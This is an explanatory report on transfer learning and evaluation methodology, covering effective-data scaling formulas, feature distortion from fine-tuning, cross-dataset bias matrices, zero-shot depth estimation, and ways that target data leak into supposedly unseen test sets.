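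Suppose that a pretrained model reaches a certain loss after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A model of the same size trained from scratch would need more Python to reach that loss. The additional amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. When Python was scarce, the following formula fitted the results well:

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

Here N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode vocabulary and position. For transfer from English text to Python, k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

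Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. Then D_F^0.18 is about 9.7 and N^0.38 is about 774, so

D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

By the formula, pretraining on English was equivalent to about 475 times the Python data that the model received. The formula is only approximate, since Hernandez and colleagues read a ratio of about 1,000 from their graph for the same case.

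With ten times as much Python, D_T grows by a factor of only 1.5, because α is small, so the ratio of D_T to D_F falls from 475 to about 72. A larger model benefits more from the same pretraining. Ten times as many weights raise D_T by a factor of 2.4, about the same as a hundred times as much Python.

Hernandez and colleagues also pretrained models on an equal mixture of English and code in other programming languages. This left β at 0.38, raised k to 210,000 and lowered α to 0.096. They interpret a smaller α as a sign that the source and target are more alike. In the example above, the new values give a D_T of about 546 million characters, nearly four times as much as with English alone.

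The formula holds only when target data are scarce, which Hernandez and colleagues define as at most a tenth of the data needed to come within 1% of the best loss a model of that size could reach. When Python data were abundant, small pretrained models did worse than small models trained from scratch, even after fine-tuning on far more data than they should have needed. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, meaning that pretraining has left the weights in a state from which further training can't fully recover. They chose their training settings for models learning English from scratch and did not investigate whether better settings would remove the problem.

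The equations also fail for direct transfer, where there is no fine-tuning and D_F is therefore zero. The formula then makes D_T zero, although a model that has read English text can already predict some Python. Hernandez and colleagues note that the equations can cover this zero-shot case only if one substitutes a tiny amount of data, such as a single character. For a model the size of GPT-3, this gives a D_T of about 370 million characters. They call the estimate speculative because the model is far larger, and the amount of data far smaller, than any they tested.

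The English text might have contained some Python, which could explain the performance without fine-tuning. The larger models did about as well as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. If the text had contained that much, adding another 0.3% should have doubled the effective amount of Python. It rose 4.5-fold instead, so most of the benefit must have come from English.

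Later work has not settled on one formula. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning*, varied the pretraining data, fine-tuning data and size of small image networks, and modelled the error as a sum:

error = E_∞ + (a term that shrinks with pretraining data) + (a term that shrinks with model size) + (a term that shrinks with fine-tuning data)

E_∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited data and an unlimited model. Each of the other terms is a power law. Pretraining data had the largest influence in the experiments and fine-tuning data the smallest. Because the terms are added, doubling the pretraining data lowers the error by the same amount whether the target has a thousand labels or a million. That conflicts with the CT results and with the common view, repeated in the 2025 survey, that pretraining helps most when target data are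 scarce. The formula also can't be used to calculate F − S, since its pretraining term becomes infinite when there are no pretraining data. The networks had at most 38 million weights, and the fit may not extend to larger ones.

### Fitting one dataset can harm others

Like S, F applies only to test examples that resemble the target training data. In EMG-FM-Bench, the training and test splits contained different recordings of the same people. When Wu and colleagues tested the fine-tuned models on new people from the same datasets, average accuracy fell by 11.1 points. MOMENT-S, the best model on people seen in training, dropped from 60.1% to 39.0%. Further training on five labelled examples per class from the new group helped in 70.2% of cases, but on average recovered less than half of the loss in macro-F1.

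Fine-tuning a model on one dataset can make it perform worse on others. Jiang and colleagues compared the original CLIP with versions adapted to ImageNet by several methods, then tested them all on ten other image collections without further training. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with averages calculated from the individual scores.

| Model | ImageNet | EuroSAT | Average of the ten other datasets |
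| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original CLIP | 66.7 | 48.3 | 65.2 |
| CoOp (prompt tuning) | 71.4 | 49.3 | 60.2 |
| CoCoOp (a later form of prompt tuning) | 71.1 | 45.7 | 65.8 |
| CLIP-Adapter | 71.6 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| CLIP-LoRA | 73.4 | 32.5 | 63.1 |

LoRA gave the highest ImageNet score, 6.7 points above the original model, but lowered accuracy on EuroSAT by 15.8 points. It also lowered accuracy on six of the other nine datasets, by at most 2.3 points, and raised it by 3.9 points on SUN397, a collection of scene photographs. CoOp barely affected accuracy on EuroSAT but did more damage elsewhere, including a loss of 11.0 points on photographs of flowers. CoCoOp improved on ImageNet with no average loss on the other datasets, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause this damage.

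The LoRA-adapted model did badly on EuroSAT because it had adapted to other data. When Jiang and colleagues used LoRA to adapt the same original CLIP weights to EuroSAT itself, with 16 labelled images per class, accuracy reached 90.7%. Only the fine-tuning data differed between the two cases.

### How fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Kumar and colleagues identified one way such damage arises. Their theory covers full fine-tuning with a new head, so it may only partly explain the results for LoRA. LoRA freezes the original weights and, in CLIP, uses class names instead of a new head.

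Suppose, for example, that each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂. Pretraining has produced a perfect feature, x₁ + x₂, which only needs to be doubled. But x₂ is zero in every target training example.

A linear probe keeps the feature fixed and learns to multiply it by 2. This gives the right answer for all inputs, including those with a nonzero x₂.

Full fine-tuning changes the multiplier and the feature together. The training examples contain no information about x₂, so the feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1 while its weight on x₁ changes. If the multiplier starts at zero and training takes very small steps, the multiplier ends at about 1.25 and the weight on x₁ at about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model gets every training example right. For an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the correct answer is 2, but the fine-tuned model gives 1.25. Training has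 changed the feature only in the direction that the target data cover. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

They proved a general version of this result for simple two-layer networks and tested the idea on real ones. In each of ten experiments, they adapted pretrained image networks to one dataset, then scored them on similar images and on images that differed systematically, such as sketches instead of photographs. Full fine-tuning averaged 85% on the similar images, compared with 83% for a linear probe, but on the different images it averaged 59%, compared with 66% for the probe. Both methods did better than training from scratch.

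Measurements inside the networks supported the explanation. Fine-tuning changed the features of images like the training data more than those of other images. Stopping training earlier did not help, because the fine-tuned network never matched the probe on the unfamiliar images at any point during training.

The effect depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between the datasets. Full fine-tuning could beat the probe on unfamiliar images when the pretrained features were weaker. It also beat the probe on CIFAR-10.1, which is very similar to CIFAR-10, the dataset the network had trained on.

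Much of the distortion occurs because the head starts from random weights, and the backbone changes to compensate while the head is still learning. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained the head first, with the backbone frozen, and then fine-tuned the whole network. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this changed the features 10 to 100 times less and raised accuracy by about 1 point on familiar images and about 10 points on unfamiliar ones.

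## How direct transfer is run, and what makes a dataset unseen

In a direct-transfer test, researchers choose the model's settings on validation data from the source datasets and then freeze its weights. They convert its outputs to the target's categories or units and use the target's labels only for scoring. The direct-transfer score, D, is valid only if the target was new to the model, and many published "zero-shot" scores do not fully meet this condition.

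### Torralba and Efros's table

In 2011, almost nobody in object recognition tested models on a dataset other than the one they had trained on. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, called this the biggest warning sign about the field's datasets. They took six collections of photographs with labelled cars and trained a classifier on each to find the images containing a car. They trained each classifier on 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, then tested it on all six collections. The classifiers predated modern neural networks and had no pretraining.

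The scores are average precision, which is 100 when all the images with a car rank above all the images without one. Of the 1,050 test images, 50 showed a car, so a random ranking would score about 5.

| Trained on | SUN09 | LabelMe | PASCAL | ImageNet | Caltech-101 | MSRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 29.5 | 16.3 | 14.6 | 16.9 | 21.9 |
| LabelMe | 14.7 | 34.0 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 43.6 | 24.5 |
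| PASCAL | 10.1 | 25.5 | 35.2 | 43.9 | 44.2 | 39.4 |
| ImageNet | 11.4 | 29.6 | 36.0 | 57.4 | 52.3 | 42.7 |
| Caltech-101 | 7.5 | 31.1 | 19.5 | 33.1 | 96.9 | 42.1 |
| MSRC | 9.3 | 27.0 | 24.9 | 32.6 | 40.3 | 68.4 |

Each row is a classifier and each column is a test set. The diagonal cells hold the from-scratch scores (S), which average 53.4, and the other cells hold the direct-transfer scores, which average 27.5. Torralba and Efros remarked that a drop this large would take a method from first place in the PASCAL competition to near the bottom.

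Comparing scores along a row can give a badly wrong estimate of how much a classifier loses on other datasets, because the test sets differ in difficulty. In the same experiment with people instead of cars, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet and averaged 33.9 elsewhere, as if it worked better on unfamiliar data. Its average was high because Caltech-101 and MSRC are easy. It scored 76.7 and 61.0 on them, while classifiers trained on those two datasets scored 99.6 and 78.4.

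Reading down a column avoids this problem because the test images stay the same. In the PASCAL column of the car table, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored slightly higher (36.0) than the one trained on PASCAL itself (35.2), a transfer gap of −0.8. In the ImageNet column, the PASCAL classifier scored 43.9 and the ImageNet one 57.4, so the gap was 13.5 in the opposite direction. Someone who compared only the two transfer scores, 43.9 and 36.0, would conclude that PASCAL was the better source.

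Torralba and Efros also looked for causes. One is that a model learns from its dataset what is not a car. They kept the cars in each test set but drew the background images from all six collections. Scores for car detectors trained on SUN09, LabelMe and PASCAL fell by 16% to 20%, so these detectors had learned to reject mainly the kinds of background their own datasets contained. The ImageNet detector's score did not fall. Label conventions contribute too. If all the cars in a dataset are racing cars seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm could learn from it that a family saloon seen from the side is also a car.

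They also expressed the loss as an exchange rate. On PASCAL's test set, one LabelMe car example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so 1,000 LabelMe examples would train a detector about as well as 260 from PASCAL. A Caltech-101 example was worth nothing on this test. Hernandez and colleagues calculated a similar quantity, effective data, for language models a decade later, but in their work the source data added to the target data instead of replacing them.

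The practice of reporting results across datasets spread slowly. Torralba and Efros later put a list online of the few recognition papers that did so, and *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) still described dataset bias as an open problem, even with the arrival of deep networks.

### Asymmetry and negative transfer in infant cries

A recent audit shows how easily a summary number can hide what such a matrix reveals. In *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals*, Wu (2027), a different Wu from the one behind the muscle-signal benchmark, studied public collections of babies' cries, labelled by what the caregiver thought the baby needed. The main task was to separate cries of pain or discomfort from all others. Wu trained a linear probe on each collection, using features from a frozen, pretrained audio network, and tested it on the held-out split of every collection. Wu did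 this for four such networks and for a set of hand-designed features, which gave five matrices, each covering three collections.

With the pretrained networks, the diagonal cells are therefore linear-probe scores, not from-scratch scores. The other cells are direct-transfer scores. The table shows the part of each matrix that covers donateacry (a noisy crowdsourced collection) and CryClass. Scores are macro-F1, where 1 is perfect.

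| Features | Tested on donateacry: trained on donateacry | Tested on donateacry: trained on CryClass | Tested on CryClass: trained on CryClass | Tested on CryClass: trained on donateacry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| wav2vec2 | 0.571 | 0.786 | 0.736 | 0.590 |
| WavLM | 0.422 | 0.695 | 0.730 | 0.561 |
| CLAP | 0.508 | 0.749 | 0.829 | 0.597 |
| AST | 0.521 | 0.623 | 0.798 | 0.637 |
| Hand-designed | 0.435 | 0.455 | 0.816 | 0.555 |

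Wu summarised each matrix with a negative-transfer ratio:

ratio = 1 − (average of the off-diagonal cells) / (average of the diagonal cells)

For wav2vec2, the diagonal cells for the three collections are 0.571, 0.736 and 0.833, and average 0.713. The ratio is 0.200, so the transfer scores average about 0.571. Across all five sets of features, the ratio ranged from 0.194 to 0.345. Of the 30 transfer cells, 18 were significantly below the diagonal cell for the same target.

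But for donateacry, training on CryClass beat training on donateacry itself in all five rows. With wav2vec2, direct transfer scored 0.215 higher than training on the target dataset when the target was donateacry, and 0.146 lower when it was CryClass. Wu measured asymmetry by subtracting one transfer score from the other, which gives 0.196 for this pair. Like a comparison along a row, this has the weakness of using scores from different test sets. If each transfer score is first compared with the score from training on its target dataset, the two directions differ by 0.361.

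The exception is less certain than five wins out of five suggest. All five classifiers were tested on the same donateacry recordings, so a chance advantage in that sample would help them all, and none of the five leads was statistically significant on its own. CryClass also had more training recordings, 541 against 315. When Wu cut CryClass to 315, training on it still gave better results for all three networks retested, by 0.10 to 0.20, but with only three random cuts the confidence interval included zero for two of them. Training-set size does not seem to fully explain the difference, and the donateacry diagonal may be low partly because the dataset's recordings and labels are poor.

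"Negative transfer" has two meanings. Wu uses it when a classifier trained on another collection does worse than one trained on the target, which is what usually happens. In much of the transfer-learning literature, it means that source data made a model worse even though the model also trained on the target, as when pretraining lowered MOMENT-B's accuracy on muscle signals. In this report's terms, Wu's meaning compares D with a model trained on the target, and the other meaning is a negative pretraining gain. A source can show negative transfer in Wu's sense without causing a negative pretraining gain.

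### From one source to several

The protocol's common name, zero-shot cross-dataset transfer, comes from *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation*, by Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues. They wanted to estimate, from a single photograph, how far away each point in the scene is. No existing dataset covered the range of scenes they wanted, so they pooled five for training and tested on six others.

| Training dataset | Images | Content and source of the depth labels |
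| --- | --- | --- |
| ReDWeb | 3,600 | Varied web images, from pairs of views |
| DIML Indoor | 220,000 | Mostly static rooms, from a depth camera |
| 3D Movies | 75,000 | Film frames, from the left-eye and right-eye views |
| MegaDepth | 130,000 | Mostly static outdoor scenes, reconstructed from many photographs |
| WSVD | 1.5 million | Web videos, from pairs of views |

The six test datasets were DIW (varied web photographs), ETH3D (laser-scanned static scenes), Sintel (computer-animated film), KITTI (driving), NYU (rooms) and TUM (people moving indoors). Ranftl and colleagues never fine-tuned on any of them.

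These datasets do not record depth in the same form. Some give metres. MegaDepth gives distances only up to an unknown scale, so a wall labelled 2 could be two metres away or twenty. The film and web-video labels give inverse depth, which is large for near points, up to both an unknown scale and an unknown constant. Ranftl and colleagues therefore trained the network to predict inverse depth with a loss that ignores scale and shift, and before scoring they aligned its predictions with each dataset's labels. One way to align, which they also used in a training loss, is to find the two numbers s and t that minimise

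Σ (s·dᵢ + t − dᵢ*)²

where dᵢ is the prediction for pixel i and dᵢ* the correct value. If the network predicts 1, 2 and 4 for three pixels and the correct values are 5, 7 and 11, then s = 2 and t = 3 make the error zero. The score thus measures whether the network got the shape of the scene right, and reveals nothing about whether it could tell a robot how many metres to drive.

The experiments began with a network trained on ReDWeb, the smallest dataset. Training it further on any one of the others worsened its average result across the six targets by 10.2% to 21.4%. The drop was largest with WSVD, which has about 400 times as many images as ReDWeb. DIML Indoor improved results on NYU by 32.3% and worsened those on KITTI by 73.0%, as one would expect from a dataset of indoor scenes. Mixing all five sources improved the average by 19.5% when each contributed equally to every training step,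 and by 22.4% with a method that optimises for a balance in which no dataset's loss can fall without another's rising.

The next table compares the five-source network with earlier models. All figures are errors, so lower is better. DIW's score reflects how often a model misjudges which of two points is nearer. The ETH3D and Sintel figures are average relative errors, and the last three columns give the percentage of pixels whose depth is off by a factor of more than 1.25.

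| Model | DIW | ETH3D | Sintel | KITTI | NYU | TUM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five sources | 12.5 | 0.129 | 0.327 | 23.9 | 9.6 | 14.3 |
| Earlier model trained on MegaDepth | 23.2 | 0.181 | 0.385 | 36.3 | 27.5 | 29.5 |
| Specialist trained on KITTI | 29.7 | 0.189 | 0.406 | 5.5 | 33.3 | 36.0 |
| Specialist trained on NYU | 28.8 | 0.195 | 0.433 | 61.6 | 8.7 | 24.7 |

The specialists did better on their own datasets, narrowly on NYU and by a wide margin on KITTI, and worse on all the others. The NYU specialist was wrong on 61.6% of pixels in driving scenes, which no one could have predicted from its 8.7% error on NYU.

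Ranftl and colleagues concluded that testing on unseen datasets is a better proxy for performance "in the wild" than testing on a held-out part of even the most diverse dataset. The specialists' failures support the view that a within-dataset score is a poor guide to performance on other scenes. But the experiments did not show that scores on unseen datasets are a better guide to performance in actual use, because the six targets were also research datasets and actual use was not measured separately.

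### Keeping target labels out of training

For direct transfer, a target dataset is unseen if the model was not trained on any of its labels, nobody used it to choose between versions of the model, and the training data contain no copies of its test items. Published studies have broken each of these conditions, often while openly describing what they did.

The most basic mistake is to include the target dataset's training split in pretraining and then call the result zero-shot because no fine-tuning followed. Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupling the Role of Data, Attention, and Losses in Multimodal Transformers*, studied models that find the photograph matching a sentence. Their definition of zero-shot matches direct transfer, and their main model fits it. They trained that model on Conceptual Captions, a set of web images with accompanying text, and tested it on the photograph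 collections Flickr30k and MSCOCO. But they also reported "zero-shot MSCOCO" scores for models whose pretraining mixture included MSCOCO's training images and captions. With one such mixture, the score was 26.4 when they sampled images from the whole pool and 37.1 when they sampled equally from each dataset, which showed the model MSCOCO much more often. Neither is a direct-transfer score, because the models had already trained on MSCOCO.

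The same thing happened with GLIP, a detector that finds whatever objects are named in a given text. In *Grounded Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested it on Flickr30K by having it locate the phrases of a caption in the image. They state that Flickr30K was part of the pretraining data, yet their appendix calls this test zero-shot. Their tests on the detection datasets COCO and LVIS come closer to the definition, since they used no labels from either for training.

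Unlabelled target data can also affect the score. In one part of the infant-cry audit, Wu continued a network's pretraining on unlabelled cries before training a classifier on CryClass labels. The first version included the recordings from the validation and test splits, without their labels. When Wu left them out, the score with all the training labels fell from 0.761 to 0.705. With ten labelled recordings per class, it rose from 0.618 to 0.655, so chance may account for part of both changes. A user who collects recordings before deploying a model could legitimately continue pretraining on them, but this is a different protocol from testing on a dataset that was not used in training at all.

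The depth-alignment step also uses target labels, though only to set a scale and a shift for images with many thousands of pixels. Alignment is fair when the labels have no fixed scale. But a good score is easier to achieve with alignment than without it, so the two kinds of score should not appear in the same column of a table.

### Choosing a model on the target

Developers save copies of a network, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during pretraining. If they test every checkpoint on the target dataset and report the best one, they have used the target's labels to choose the weights, even though they never trained on those labels.

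Part of the resulting bias is luck, as with the StarVLA scores. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest-scoring checkpoint will then appear about 1.5 points better than it is. Real checkpoints from one run make many of the same mistakes on the same images, so the bias from luck is usually smaller.

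The rest of the bias comes from real differences between checkpoints that a user with no target labels could not have detected. Li and colleagues found that GLIP's LVIS score tended to fall as pretraining went on, which they attributed to overfitting, so they tracked performance on a 5,000-image LVIS validation subset and reported results from the best checkpoint. They did the same with the Flickr30K validation set. For COCO, they reduced the learning rate when the zero-shot COCO score stopped rising, so the target influenced the training schedule. Someone applying the same recipe to a new kind of image would have had no such scores to guide them and might have stopped at a worse point. Li and colleagues do not report what the final checkpoint would have scored on LVIS, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

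GLIP's score depends on the wording of the object names in its prompt. Li and colleagues tested it on 13 small detection datasets and rewrote the category names for six of them.

| Dataset | Test images | Original wording | Score | New wording | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mushrooms | 5 | Cow; Chanterelle | 13.6 | flat mushroom; yellow mushroom | 73.8 |
| EgoHands | 480 | hand | 22.1 | hand of a person | 50.0 |
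| Packages | 3 | package | 50.0 | there is a package on the porch | 72.3 |
| Rabbits | 10 | Cottontail-Rabbits | 68.0 | rabbit | 70.2 |
| Aquarium | 63 | penguin; puffin; stingray | 17.7 | the same names with short descriptions | 18.4 |
| Pothole | 67 | pothole | 17.8 | there are some holes on the road | 17.7 |

This version of GLIP's reported average over the 13 datasets, 46.5, uses the reworded prompts. With the original scores, the average is 37.8, so the rewording adds nearly nine points. Most of that gain comes from two datasets with eight test images in total.

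Whether this breaks the protocol depends on how the researchers found the wording. A user who knows that the mushrooms are flat or yellow can write that down without any labelled images, and GLIP's ability to use that information is a real strength. But trying several wordings and keeping the one with the highest score is selection on the target. Li and colleagues kept the new Pothole wording because it had helped another version of GLIP, though not the one in the table, so they had looked at scores on the target datasets when deciding.

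Thresholds raise the same issue. A classifier usually outputs a number between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as positive. The best threshold often differs between datasets, especially if the target has far fewer positive cases than the source. A hospital without labelled recordings can't work out the best threshold for its own patients, so a direct-transfer test should use one chosen on source data. Average precision needs no threshold because it depends only on how the model ranks the cases, but it doesn't measure how well the model would do with a fixed one.

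Ideally, researchers make all these choices using source data. Wu selected the classifier's one adjustable setting on the validation split of the source collection. Ranftl and colleagues chose their loss function on validation images from three of the training datasets, but they were less strict about the mixture of sources. They used single-source results on the six targets to decide the order in which to add datasets, then picked the best of eight mixtures by its average on those same targets. This probably did little harm, since the best mixture contained all the data and most people would have chosen it anyway.

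A dataset that is neither source nor target can also be used to choose a checkpoint. Hendricks and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 100,000 steps, picked the one that did best on Flickr30k's validation set, and used it for their other tests. Their Flickr30k score therefore involved selection on the target, but the MSCOCO score of a model that had not trained on MSCOCO did not, because the checkpoint was chosen on Flickr30k.

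### Finding test items in the training data

Test overlap means that the pretraining data contain target test items or near copies of them. The model can then score well by recalling an answer instead of working it out. Researchers look for test overlap in four main ways.

The simplest way to keep a dataset unseen is to exclude all of it from training. Li and colleagues removed COCO images from GLIP's main pretraining data, including those that appear inside other datasets, such as Visual Genome. They also trained one model on a larger mixture that contained some of COCO's validation images, so for that model they reported only the score on COCO's separate test set.

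Excluding datasets by name fails when the same data circulate under several names, which is common among small public datasets. Wu found that an early version of one infant-cry dataset, DeepInfant, was a repackaged copy of donateacry, and that all the "hungry" recordings in another, the Baby Crying Sound Dataset, were exact copies from donateacry. Someone who trained on either and tested on donateacry would have wrongly believed the target was unseen. *A Dataset-Centric Benchmark of Deep Learning Methods for Grape Leaf Disease Classification* (Canoski, Spasev and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for exact image reuse among collections of diseased vine leaves, because several were derived from others.

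A second method is to match identifiers. Hendricks and colleagues used the number that the photo site Flickr gives each upload to remove the Flickr30k and MSCOCO validation and test images from their pretraining data. This was quick and reliable for images from Flickr, but it could not work for Conceptual Captions, the dataset used for their main model, because those images came from elsewhere on the web and have no Flickr numbers.

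Exact search compares files using a short code, called a hash, computed from the contents of each file. Identical files produce identical hashes. Wu compared both hashes and file names, and removed 1,247 duplicates before training any models. These were 781 of the 988 recordings in the Baby Crying Sound Dataset and 466 of the 597 in DeepInfant.

But changing a single byte changes the hash, so hashing misses copies that have been trimmed, resized or saved in another format. Near-duplicate search can find these by using a network to turn each item into a list of numbers, then looking for pairs of lists with a high cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. Between donateacry and CryClass, Wu found 1,592 pairs above 0.95, 157 above 0.98 and 15 above 0.99. A second network confirmed the top 15, which appear to be re-encoded donateacry recordings inside CryClass.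 Deciding how many of the other pairs are copies takes judgement, since two different babies can sound alike, and any cut-off will miss some copies or discard some genuine recordings.

These copies do not explain why CryClass was a better source for donateacry than donateacry itself. Wu deleted all 312 recordings involved in any cross-collection pair above 0.98 and repeated the experiment for three of the networks. With wav2vec2, transfer from CryClass to donateacry then scored 0.803, up from 0.786, while the score from training on donateacry fell from 0.571 to 0.442, partly because there were fewer recordings left to learn from.

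Overlap between the training and test splits can also distort the within-dataset score, and a search of only the pretraining data will miss it. CryClass contained 13 pairs of recordings with the same waveform but different hashes, with one recording of each pair in the training split and the other in the test split. Another collection had slices of one long recording in both splits. Across the three collections, Wu removed 65 suspicious test recordings, which changed the within-dataset scores by between −0.072 and +0.015. When copies inflate the within-dataset scores but not the transfer scores, the loss from moving to a new dataset looks larger than it is.

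Removing every copy of the test images from web-scale pretraining data may be impractical, but researchers can measure how much the copies affect accuracy. The CLIP paper, whose model was trained on 400 million images with text, used a near-duplicate detector on 35 test datasets and compared accuracy on each full test set with accuracy on the images that had no match. The median overlap was 2.2%, and the largest gain attributable to overlap was 0.6 points, on a dataset of bird photographs. On a dataset that asks which country a photograph comes from, 21.5% of test images had a match, but accuracy rose by only 0.2 points because the text paired with those images in training often did not mention the place.

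That result depends on what the model learned alongside the image. A copy seen in training helps far more if it came with the correct answer, and could do harm if it came with the wrong one. Before removing duplicates, Wu found 349 groups of identical infant-cry recordings that had different labels in different collections, 292 of them differing on whether the baby was hungry. A model that had memorised one collection's labels would be marked wrong on these recordings when tested on another. Papers that report an overlap count should therefore report a second score, computed without the overlapping items.

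None of these methods detects whether a model was trained on very similar tasks if the training data contained none of the test items. For example, Objects365, one of GLIP's training sources, includes all 80 of COCO's categories, so GLIP had been trained extensively to find the same kinds of object in other photographs.

### When the training data are undisclosed

All four checks require access to the pretraining data, or at least a reliable list of what they contain. Without that, a tester can truthfully report that they didn't train on the target dataset or use its labels to make any choices, but not that the target was unseen. They can accurately describe the result as a score for the released model without further training, with unknown overlap between the target and the pretraining data.

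Such a score can still answer practical questions. Someone deciding whether to use a model on their private photographs can test it on them, and if those photographs have never left their computer, they need not know what else the model has trained on. A public dataset cannot have been in the pretraining data if researchers recorded it after the developer froze the weights. The recording date matters here, not the publication date, because a benchmark published this year may consist of photographs that have been online for a decade. Testing an online service also requires a fixed version, because the developer can replace the model behind it without changing its name.

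Wu gave the infant-cry recordings to Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a general audio-and-language model available through an online service, and asked it to choose among five needs. It scored 0.155 on 60 donateacry recordings, below every classifier trained on that collection. Donateacry has been public since 2017, so the model may well have trained on it. That would make a high score hard to trust, but it does little to explain a low one, since overlap normally raises scores. The conflicting labels leave a small doubt, because the model could have learned the same cry with a different label.

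Comparing two models with undisclosed training data gives even weaker evidence. If one scores 80 on a public dataset and the other 75, the difference may come from a better design, more relevant pretraining or copies of the test items in the training data, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. The higher score is a reason to try that model first, but not evidence that its method generalises better.

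## Why direct transfer is the stricter test, and where it misleads

Direct transfer is a stricter test of generalisation than fine-tuning when the target dataset is unseen, because a model can get a high direct-transfer score, D, only by using what it learned from the source data. A fine-tuned model also learns from the target's labels, which can hide faults in what it learned earlier. But D can be misleading when, for example, the source and target datasets label things differently, because even a model that generalises well can then get a low score.

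### The argument and its conditions

A network learns some cues that hold in almost any dataset, such as the shape of a car, and others that hold only in the source dataset, such as the white square in Birchfield's car images. Both kinds of cue work on the source's own test split.

Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients with a portable machine that leaves a mark on the image. Model A learns to diagnose pneumonia from the mark, and model B from the lungs. At a second hospital, half the patients are ill and the mark is unrelated to illness.

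| Model | Relies on | Accuracy at the first hospital | D at the second | F at the second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The mark | 95% | 50% | 85% |
| B | The lungs | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Fine-tuning on the second hospital's labels penalises model A for every wrong answer it bases on the mark, so it learns to use the lungs instead. Both models end at 85%, and a network trained from scratch there might do the same. Only direct transfer shows that model A had learned nothing useful about pneumonia before fine-tuning.

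F also doesn't measure how well the repaired model would work at a third hospital. The model may have learned a new cue specific to the second hospital, or fine-tuning may have distorted features that are rarely useful for the second hospital's images.

The argument works only if the cue no longer predicts the label in the target dataset. If the second hospital also used a portable machine for its sickest patients, A would score about 95% there under direct transfer, and D would be as misleading as the score from the first hospital. High scores on several dissimilar targets are therefore much better evidence of generalisation than a high score on one. A low D means little without S, the from-scratch score on the same target, because the target may be hard.

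Fine-tuning must also change the model enough to improve its predictions on the target, or F will hardly differ from D. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on a language model's internal activity while it reasoned about a multiple-choice question, to predict which option it would finally choose. The source was MMLU-Redux, a broad set of exam questions, and the target was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 harder science questions. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe scored 67.77% under direct transfer and 67.78% after fine-tuning. For GPT-OSS, the scores were 50.74% and 50.95%.

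This result does not show that the probes had nothing to repair, because the fine-tuning used only 19 questions and a learning rate one hundredth of the original. When Boppana and colleagues had trained randomly initialised probes at that low rate, the probes were still at about 25%, which is chance level, after 20 passes through the MMLU-Redux training questions. The fine-tuned probes were probably almost identical to the originals. Both datasets also use four options labelled A to D, so testing on the target dataset would not have revealed whether a probe depended on that format.

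D is stricter, but it isn't the right score for every purpose. A hospital that has labelled its own images and plans to fine-tune needs to know F.

### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier trained on one dataset can do on another. It applies to tasks with two classes, where the error is the proportion of wrong answers:

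target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ

The version for real data has a further term, because researchers must estimate the divergence from a limited sample.

The source error is the classifier's error on new examples from the source. The divergence measures how much the inputs of the two datasets differ, relative to the class of models under study. Any two classifiers from that class disagree at some rate on source inputs and at some rate on target inputs, and half the divergence is the largest difference between those two rates across all pairs. λ is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

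The proof compares the trained classifier, h, with the classifier that reaches this lowest total, h*:

1. If h is wrong on a target example, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h* plus their rate of disagreement on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement on the target is at most their disagreement on the source plus half the divergence.
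3. They disagree on a source example only if one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

The target error of h is therefore at most the sum of its source error, half the divergence, and λ, which is the total of the two errors of h*. For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 10% and λ is 4%, the target error is at most 19%.

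The bound gives only an upper limit. In this example the target error could be 19% or 2%, so a large divergence doesn't prove that transfer will fail. Researchers can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If the classifier has an error rate of e on equal numbers of each, the estimated half-divergence is 1 − 2e. An error rate of 10% gives 0.8, so the bound on target error would be at least 80%, on a task where guessing is wrong 50% of the time. Modern networks separate image collections about that well, which makes the bound nearly useless as a numerical forecast. Yet two collections that are easy to tell apart may differ only in something harmless, such as a watermark.

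The divergence is more useful for comparing sources than for bounding the error on a target. Ben-David and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort Amazon product reviews into positive and negative, with clothing reviews as the target. With book or DVD reviews as the source, the estimated divergence was so large that the bound guaranteed nothing. But sources with a larger estimated divergence led to higher error on clothing reviews.

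Label conventions affect the bound through λ. Suppose 10% of the images in each of two datasets show vans, and one dataset counts vans as cars while the other does not. If the van images look alike in both, any classifier must give the same answer for both, and that answer is wrong in one of them. Its error rates on the two datasets therefore add up to at least 10%, so λ is at least 0.10, however large or well trained the model is.

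If a flexible classifier can tell from the images which dataset they come from, it could learn both rules, and λ could fall to zero. But the divergence would then be large, so the bound still wouldn't guarantee low error on the target. In practice, a model trained only on the source has no way to learn the target's rule.

Estimating λ requires target labels, and anyone with enough of them would have little need for a classifier trained on another dataset. For the product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues assumed that λ was negligible because positive words tend to be positive for any product.

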